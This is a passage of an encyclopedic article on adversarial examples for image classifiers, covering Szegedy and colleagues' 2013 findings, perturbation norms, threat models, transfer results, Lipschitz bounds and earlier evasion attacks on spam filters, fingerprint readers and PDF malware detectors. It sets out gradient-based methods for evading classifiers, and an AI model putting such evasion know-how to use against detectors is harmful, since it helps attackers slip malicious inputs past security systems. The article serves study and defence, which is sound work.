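# Adversarial examples in deep neural network vision: their discovery, and how digital and physical attacks differ

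## Image classifiers and the terms used for attacks on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. The name dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), in which the researchers altered the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

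Researchers have since made this kind of change in two settings. Some edit the pixel values directly. Others print stickers, build objects or shine light on a scene, and a camera then produces the pixels. Both settings share much of the mathematics, which depends on what a classifier computes.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a vector x of 150,528 numbers. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in many of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels.

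A deep network processes this vector in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, has eight layers with weights. Five are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. The first uses 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. In the last three layers, every input feeds every output, and the final layer produces 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class.

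A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. A further number, the loss, measures how wrong the output is for a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. In the example the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is the right one and about 2.41 if the third is.

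Training lowers the loss. A procedure called back-propagation works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. These slopes together form the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, again and again, over a large set of images. But the loss depends on the image as much as on the weights, and back-propagation can just as well deliver a slope for every pixel. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and η and α for the sizes of the steps, the two uses look like this:

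- Training: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y)
- Attack: x ← x + α ∇_x L(θ, x, y)

In training the images stay fixed and the weights move towards a lower loss. In the attack the weights stay fixed and the image moves towards a higher one. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead lowers the loss computed for that label.)

The input gradient has uses other than attacks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a related gradient, that of a class score, to find out what a network had learned. Near a given image, a linear function approximates the score of a class, S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w holds the slope for each pixel. The largest entries of w belong to the pixels where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan and colleagues used w to map where the object is in the photograph, but an attacker can also use it to choose which pixels to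 change.

Suppose the slopes of the loss with respect to four pixels are 5, 4, 0 and 10, and someone raises those pixels by 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.02. The loss then rises by roughly 5 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.29. This estimate is accurate only close to the starting image, because the network as a whole is not linear.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs between 0 and 1 after rounding them, so 0.8 and 0.6 should give 1, while 0.7 and 0.3 should give 0. A plot of the output's slope with respect to one input shows where the boundary between the two answers lies. Near that boundary, a small change to one input switches the output.

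### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation r is the difference between the altered input and the original. For the four pixels above, r = (0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.02). Three measures of its size recur in the literature:

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for r |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | root of the summed squares, √0.0006 | about 0.0245 |
| L-infinity norm | largest single change | 0.02 |
| Root-mean-square distortion | root of the averaged squares, √(0.0006 / 4) | about 0.0122 |

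The root-mean-square figure is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. The difference between the two is small on four pixels, but if the same pattern repeats across the whole colour picture of 150,528 numbers, the L2 norm grows to about 4.75, while the L-infinity norm stays at 0.02 and the root-mean-square distortion at 0.0122.

This makes it easy to misread published numbers. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for the ostrich pictures. If that is a root-mean-square value on the 0-to-1 scale, as in their other experiments, it equals less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the L2 distance "root-mean-square", but their printed formula sums the squares without averaging them. The pixel scale also varies between papers. Biggio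 and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, show a picture of a laundry detergent in which the changes become barely visible only above an L2 value of 150 to 200. That is plausible only if the pixels run from 0 to 255, and they note that the value also depends on the size of the image.

Most experiments fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. An L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An L2 budget lets the attacker make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few. Some researchers look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Others fix the budget and look for the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli argue for the second approach wherever security is the concern, and they call it a misconception that adversarial examples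 should be minimally perturbed. Finding the smallest perturbation shows how sensitive a model is, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the first change that works if the budget allows a larger one.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe norm-bounded attacks as a highly limited match for real threats. They still defend using them, because a norm allows precise, testable claims, and a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Norms also leave out some attacks. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, give the example of a visible pattern confined to one part of the image. To cover such cases, they replace the norm with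 a looser condition, that the altered image must be one that people would perceive as clean, or would allow, for the original label.

### An example and an attack

An adversarial example is a deliberately altered input that a model gets wrong, although it got the original right. An input is adversarial only relative to a particular model, since a second model may classify the same image correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that not all papers require the model to have classified the original correctly. Dropping this requirement can make an attack look more effective than it is. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker who accepts the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change 20% of the images.

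An adversarial attack is something a person does, and a threat model states that person's goal, knowledge of the model and means of changing its input. Researchers can also study adversarial examples with no attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues list two reasons to do so: to compare machine vision with human vision and to find a system's worst case. Random testing is poor at finding the worst case because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

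The attacker in a threat model is hypothetical, and the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that this attacker may bear no relation to real ones. For example, papers often describe an altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to carry out this attack.

A targeted attack aims to produce one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. The ostrich pictures came from a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. Their difficulty also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a randomly chosen label, the easiest label and the hardest. The security literature sometimes uses "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks aimed at particular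 samples or users, and call an attack that aims for a chosen wrong label "error-specific".

Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. They may be able to submit images and see the returned probabilities or only the returned label, or they may have no access at all. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on. That is often enough to train or borrow a surrogate model, a stand-in whose gradients the attacker can compute, and use it to make an example that may also mislead the target. If the example does mislead the target, researchers say that it transfers.

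The assumption of white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the system works, even though this may seem too generous to the attacker. A model that withstands fully informed attackers also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

Digital and physical attacks differ in what the attacker can change. In a digital attack, the attacker sets the pixel values that the model receives. Carlini and colleagues point out that research on adversarial examples commonly assumes this ability without saying so. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object, a scene or its lighting, and a sensor turns the result into the model's input. If f is the model, the digital attacker chooses x′ in f(x′). The physical attacker chooses only an altered scene s′, and the model receives x′ = c(s′, v), where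 c is the camera and v stands for whatever the attacker does not control, such as the distance and angle of view. Because the attacker does not edit the resulting image, it is "clean" as Akhtar and colleagues use the word, even though it shows a manipulated scene.

Akhtar and colleagues reserve the term "real-world attack" for tests on deployed systems, whether the attack is digital or physical. Uploading a doctored file to a commercial photo service, for example, is a digital attack on a deployed system. If a researcher photographs a printed picture and feeds the photograph to a model used only in the laboratory, the attack is physical but not "real-world" in this sense. Physical attacks, like digital ones, can be white-box or black-box, and targeted or untargeted.

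These distinctions affect how an attack's success rate should be interpreted. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on machines operating in the physical world, treats success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model, and as not directly comparable between threat models or objectives. A 90% success rate for a white-box, digital, untargeted attack gives little idea of how often a printed object would produce one chosen label from a model the attacker has never seen.

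### Classifiers and object detectors

A classifier returns one label for a whole image, whatever the image contains. An object detector finds the objects in an image and draws a labelled box round each. Many detectors score a large number of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, discard those with low scores and merge those that overlap. Cars and surveillance cameras need detectors because a street scene contains many objects at unknown positions. However, classifiers are simpler to study, and most of the early attacks targeted them.

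A classifier can only err by giving a wrong label, but a detector can also miss an object entirely, which is what an attacker wants when hiding a person or a stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that causing a miss is harder than fooling a classifier because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes at different scales, rather than a single decision. The detector still finds a stop sign if even one box around it keeps the correct label and a high enough score.

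## What Szegedy and colleagues did and found in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues put *Intriguing properties of neural networks* online on 21 December 2013, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, had come across adversarial examples in 2011. In Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, an undated interview, he recalls setting the examples aside for almost two years, although he and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on several odd findings about neural networks. Some of the others involved dropped out, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples with a title meant for a broader collection.

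Earlier in 2013, Biggio and colleagues had published a gradient-based method of fooling a classifier by altering its input, so Szegedy and colleagues were not the first to do this. But the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) traces the wide interest in such attacks among vision researchers to Szegedy and colleagues' results. In 2024, ICLR named their paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

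### Two properties

One of the two "intriguing properties" concerns single units, the individual numbers that a layer of the network produces. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. If those images shared a theme, such as white flowers, they took the unit to be a detector for it. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of units. They collected the images x with the largest values of vᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for x and v is a random vector. They compared these images with those for single units, both in AlexNet and in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two sets looked equally coherent, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

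Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to this in a reading group in November 2014. He wrote in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, and asked how much they would read into a random set of training images of the same size. *Network Dissection* (2017) describes a more controlled test. The researchers applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which mixes the units without changing what the network as a whole can compute, and counted how many visual concepts matched a single unit at each degree of rotation. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that individual units match most concepts better than linear combinations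 do. So the 2013 claim about units was too strong, at least for that layer.

The other property, which made the paper famous, is that an imperceptible change to an image can change the label a deep network gives it. Szegedy and colleagues found such changes for practically every image they tried. Deep networks were already known to generalise well: they can correctly label a picture that is far, pixel by pixel, from anything in their training data, such as a known object from a new angle. Researchers who tried to explain this had assumed that a network would at least keep the same label very close to a training image. The assumption seems reasonable, because an imperceptible change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, and many older machine learning methods build it in explicitly.

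### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Take an image x, a classifier f that returns a label, and a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation r that produces the label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A solution exists as long as the network gives the label l to at least one image, since r could change the original picture into that one. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that this does not guarantee a small r. Szegedy and colleagues therefore had to show how small r could be.

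The problem is hard to solve as it stands. The label f(x + r) stays constant as r changes and then jumps, so it has no useful slope to follow. The set of images with label l can also have any shape, in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss falls smoothly as the network assigns more probability to l, so an optimizer can follow its gradient. The constant c sets the penalty for a larger perturbation. If c is very high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if c is very low, the solution changes the image more than it needs to.

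As a made-up example, let r be a single number ≥ 0 and suppose the loss for the target label is ln(1 + e^(1 − 10r)), so that the label flips once r passes 0.1. With c = 1, the sum is smallest at r ≈ 0.32, which is much larger than needed. With c = 4, the solution is r ≈ 0.14, which still works. With c = 6, it is r ≈ 0.06, which is too small. A line search over c closes in on the boundary between success and failure, here c = 5 and r = 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c that gives the label l, but with c in front of |r|, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem in their restatement by using whichever c gives the closest adversarial example. They also square the distance.

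For each c, Szegedy and colleagues did the minimisation with an algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent steps downhill using only the slope. Newton's method also uses the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, so it can take longer steps in directions where the slope changes slowly and shorter ones where it changes quickly. But for 150,528 pixel values, a full table of curvatures has about 22.7 billion entries. BFGS, named after the mathematicians Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients at successive steps. The L stands for limited memory, because the algorithm keeps only the last few steps instead of the full table. The box constraint confines every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

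According to Szegedy and colleagues, this procedure finds the true minimum if the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. A deep network's loss generally has many valleys, and L-BFGS settles in one while a smaller r may lie in another. The distortion an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest one possible, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) explains. A later method based on linear programming did find smaller perturbations than L-BFGS. So the 2013 figures, if anything, understate how sensitive the networks were.

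### What the search found

For every network and sample they studied, Szegedy and colleagues report finding an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The distortion for AlexNet averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels, over 64 images. They chose the published examples at random and discarded none.

They also tested QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on top of its last layer to decide whether an image showed a car. It recognised the original photographs of cars but not the altered versions. The evidence for QuocNet consists of pictures, and most of the measurements come from six much smaller models trained on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. Three were linear classifiers with no hidden layers, which differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large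 weights during training. Two others had two hidden layers each. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, which learns features by trying to reproduce its input.

| MNIST model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion that brings accuracy to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
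| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear models show that the effect doesn't require depth. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) remarked in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people had often read these results as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion that the linear model could withstand, but that model misread one in five unaltered digits.

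A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, nine times the figure for AlexNet. On a black background it shows up as faint smudges, although the digits stay easy to read. The word "imperceptible" fits the altered photographs but overstates how well the changes to the digits are hidden. By contrast, the L2 norm, which grows with the size of the image, is higher for the photographs (about 2.5 at 224 by 224 pixels) than for the digits (about 1.7).

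Szegedy and colleagues compared these perturbations with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hard for people to read, but the model still classified 51% of them correctly. The adversarial perturbations were about one-sixteenth as large and left none correctly classified. Random noise of a similar size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in either network with two hidden layers. The errors evidently depend on the direction of the change, and a random direction almost never causes one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this as the reason for searching by optimisation, since random sampling around an image is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples.

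### How often other networks made the same mistake

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these errors were peculiar to one network's weights by giving images altered to mislead one network to other networks. They claimed that "a relatively large fraction" of the images also misled networks with different numbers of layers, different regularisation or different initial weights, and networks trained on different data.

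For the three models with hidden layers, the error rates on altered training digits were as follows. The average distortion is in brackets.

| Digits altered for | Error, 100-unit layers | Error, 200-unit layers | Error, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit layers (0.058) | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit layers (0.065) | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder (0.086) | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Nothing: random noise (0.1) | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

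Every entry is higher than the one for noise, and most are far below half. The results for the linear models are more striking but need careful interpretation. Digits altered for the linear model with the strongest weight decay caused errors of 48.1%, 47% and 34.4% in the three models above, but their distortion was 0.14, more than twice that of the 100-unit network's own examples. Digits altered for the linear model with the weakest decay, which had a distortion of 0.062, caused errors of only 2%, 3.9% and 2.7%. In the other direction, the linear model with the strongest decay misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network, but this is not evidence of transfer because it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

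In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues varied the training data by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A, with two layers of 100 units, and network B, with layers of 123 and 456 units, on one half. Network C had the same design as A but was trained on the other half. This time they altered test images, which none of the networks had trained on. They also repeated the test after scaling up each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

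| Test digits altered for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smallest perturbation (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B, smallest perturbation (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, smallest perturbation (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Nothing: random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
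| C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing: random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C misread about 2.1% of the test digits before anyone altered them. The smallest perturbations for A raised that to 5.9%, or roughly one extra mistake in every 26 digits, which is clearly more than noise caused but hardly a large fraction. When the perturbations were stretched to a distortion of 0.1, a network trained on the other half of the data misread between 22% and 50% of the digits, compared with less than 3% for noise of the same size. The claim therefore holds for the stretched perturbations, but for the smallest ones it holds only in comparison with noise.

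The smallest perturbations are also a harsh test of transfer. By design, they carry an image just past the point where the first network changes its answer, so a second network that changes its answer slightly further on will still be right. (Szegedy and colleagues describe the stretching as an average increase of 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. The smaller number is 40% below the larger one, which may be where the figure comes from.)

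Both experiments used MNIST and networks without convolutional layers. The 2013 results include no transfer rate for AlexNet or QuocNet, so they don't show how often a photograph altered to mislead one classifier would also mislead another. Later summaries can make the evidence sound stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, list as one of the findings that a variety of classifiers often misclassify the same adversarial example.

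### Bounding how far a small change can grow

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to explain how such a small change at the input could become a large one at the output. Their tool was the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If φ(x) is now the output of the whole network and L is its Lipschitz constant, then

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

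for every x and r. Each layer has a constant of its own. For a fully connected layer, it is at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Replacing negative values with zero never increases a distance. Since a perturbation passes through the layers in turn, the product of their constants is an upper bound on L.

For AlexNet, they calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, excluding the network's normalisation layers. They also assumed that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, never increases a distance. According to *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), this is true only if the windows don't overlap. AlexNet's windows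 are three units wide and move two units at a time, so one value can be the maximum in four windows at once, and pooling can increase a distance by a factor of up to √4 = 2. Three such layers multiply the bound by 8, to about 6.3 million.

A small bound would have been valuable. Suppose the scores of the top two classes differ by δ. The smallest change that ties them lowers the higher score by δ/2 and raises the lower one by δ/2, a distance of δ/√2 in the space of scores. So a perturbation r cannot change the label if L‖r‖ < δ/√2. For a gap of 10 and a bound of 790,000, the label is guaranteed safe only against perturbations with an L2 norm below about 0.000009. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet were at least a quarter of a million times larger, so the guarantee has no practical use.

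But a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues stress. For example, one layer might multiply its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer might multiply them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the next. Computing the exact constant is impractical for a large network because the problem is NP-hard, as Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018, according to *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021).

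Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product of the layer bounds can be. For the convolutional layers of one trained version of AlexNet, it was about 2,510. They then calculated the most these layers could stretch a tiny change to each of 500 photographs, and the largest value was 1.44. Across a million pairs of photographs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was only 0.00732. The largest stretch of a tiny change was therefore about 200 times the largest ratio between sampled photographs. This gap fits the contrast between adversarial perturbations and ordinary variation much better than the product does.

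Shalizi had made a related objection in 2014, finding the explanation unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, whereas adversarial examples depend on behaviour near a particular image. Bounds that apply only near one image are tighter. For a small MNIST network, the local method in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* raised the guaranteed safe distance around a test image about a hundredfold, from 0.00051 to 0.052. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so "steep" would be accurate where the 2013 abstract calls the networks' mappings "fairly discontinuous". Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the layer bounds during training but did not report trying it.

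### The first adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether training a network on adversarial examples could remove the weaknesses those examples exposed. They used an MNIST network with two 100-unit layers. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples computed for the current version of the network. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

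Szegedy and colleagues saw this gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the input images, and used the results to train the layers above. They kept a separate pool of perturbed examples for each layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the input.

The gain is also small. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, training on adversarial examples gave about 40 fewer errors than weight decay and about 10 fewer than dropout, and Szegedy and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. More importantly, these error rates are for ordinary digits, so they show that the training improved generalisation, but not whether a new search would have needed larger perturbations to fool the trained network. Shalizi suspected that training might only move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

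Computation time was another obstacle, because every example required its own run of L-BFGS. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the procedure as too slow for adversarial training on large datasets, and Goodfellow and colleagues also say that the approach was not practical at the time.

### Rare but everywhere

The networks made few mistakes on new images, yet almost every image had a misclassified neighbour. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so improbable that ordinary test images almost never fall into one, yet so densely spread that almost every image is near one. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

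The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact. Because the network's scores are continuous, when it misclassifies an image by a clear margin, it gives all sufficiently similar images the same wrong label. The pockets would therefore have some volume, while the rational numbers have none. The picture doesn't fit linear classifiers well either. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for them too, but the images a linear classifier assigns to a given label form a single convex region, not scattered pockets. They admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur, and left the conjecture for others to test. David Choi, a member of Shalizi's reading group, proposed that the cause might be high dimension in general, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, and so most images may lie close to some boundary between labels.

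### No attacker and no camera

Although Szegedy and colleagues used the word "adversarial", they did not describe an attacker, what an attacker might know about a classifier, or how an attacker would get an altered image into it. They had full access to each network they searched, and they measured transfer to learn whether the errors were accidents of one model or one training set. Transfer also makes attacks through a surrogate model possible, but they did not present this as a threat. Alexandr Wang, who interviewed Szegedy for Scale AI, remarked that Szegedy and colleagues had not framed their findings as a matter of safety, which is now the main context in which people discuss them.

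The experiments were entirely digital. Szegedy and colleagues did not print or photograph an altered image, or test whether the wrong label remained when the angle, distance or light changed. Each search produced a perturbation for one image in a fixed position, and the optimisation did not account for other conditions.

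## Earlier evasion attacks and how the example became an attack

Szegedy and colleagues had no attacker in mind, but by 2013 security researchers had spent about ten years studying people who try to fool classifiers. They call it evasion when someone alters an input at test time, after training, so that the classifier fails to flag it. Most of their classifiers sorted e-mails or files rather than photographs.

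### Spam filters and gelatin fingers

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled filtering as a game against a spammer who knows all the weights. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message through. Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold and the spammer can add words with weights of −1.5, −1 and −0.8. Two words aren't enough, but all three bring the sum down by 3.3. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the "minimum cost camouflage". Szegedy and colleagues also searched for the smallest change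 that alters the label, but they measured changes to pixels instead of counting words.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In one setting, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 after the simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to counter the spammer's best strategy, which missed 93 messages after words were added. But building this filter required knowing the spammer's costs, and it was designed on the assumption that the spammer was still attacking the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two values, because words the spammer overused stopped working, fell out of use and then became useful again.

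In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how far a spammer could get without such knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently, on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. They estimated that 112 such words from Reuters news articles would get the median blocked message past the naive Bayes filter, and that 149 from Usenet discussions would get it past the maximum entropy filter.

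A spammer who can send test messages needs far fewer words. Lowd and Meek's method, which would now be called a black-box attack, starts from one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and adds or removes words until it has two messages that differ by one word but receive different labels. It then adds each candidate word to the blocked message of that pair, and a word is good if the message now gets through. Thirty of the best words found by a refinement of this method were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

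*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, offered a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, with spam filtering and intrusion detection as examples. Biggio and Roli use an extended version. Causative attacks tamper with the training data, while exploratory attacks change only the inputs to the trained classifier. An attack on integrity gets a harmful input through without disturbing normal operation, and an attack on availability makes the system unusable for legitimate users. Spam padded with good words is an exploratory attack on integrity, and so is an altered photograph that someone uses to get past an image classifier.

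All these attacks were digital, but an even earlier one was physical. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (2002), Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues cast gelatin fingers in moulds pressed from live fingers or made from prints left on glass. They tested the gelatin fingers on 11 fingerprint readers with optical or capacitive sensors, and the readers accepted them at what they call extremely high rates. Five people carried out hundreds of trials, according to Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002).

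Biggio and Roli count the gummy fingers made by Matsumoto and colleagues among the forerunners of adversarial examples. But the gelatin carried a copy of a genuine print, so the system recognised the pattern correctly and failed only to detect that the finger wasn't living. Matsumoto and colleagues also didn't need to compute anything from the matching software.

### The gradient attack of September 2013

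By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers, such as the spam filters above, were easy to evade. Some hoped that non-linear ones would hold up better. Early in 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files around a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the detector, and they suggested that its non-linearity made it robust. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and asking what would happen if someone designed an attack for a non-linear classifier. A classifier's gradient shows which features to change, whether or not the classifier is linear.

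The result was the paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Their classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a measure of distance and d_max is the largest change allowed. A score just below zero would be enough to evade the classifier, but the defender could then block the input by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore push the score as low as the limit on distance permits. The search works as follows:

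1. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until a step makes almost no further difference.

A linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, has the gradient w everywhere, so every step goes in the same direction, but the gradient of a non-linear SVM or a neural network changes from point to point.

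Two things can go wrong. The search may get stuck where the score is flat but still positive. It may also wander into a region where there was hardly any training data. Nothing in training fixes the score there, so if the attacker is working with a surrogate model, the real classifier may well disagree with it. Biggio and colleagues' remedy is a second term:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

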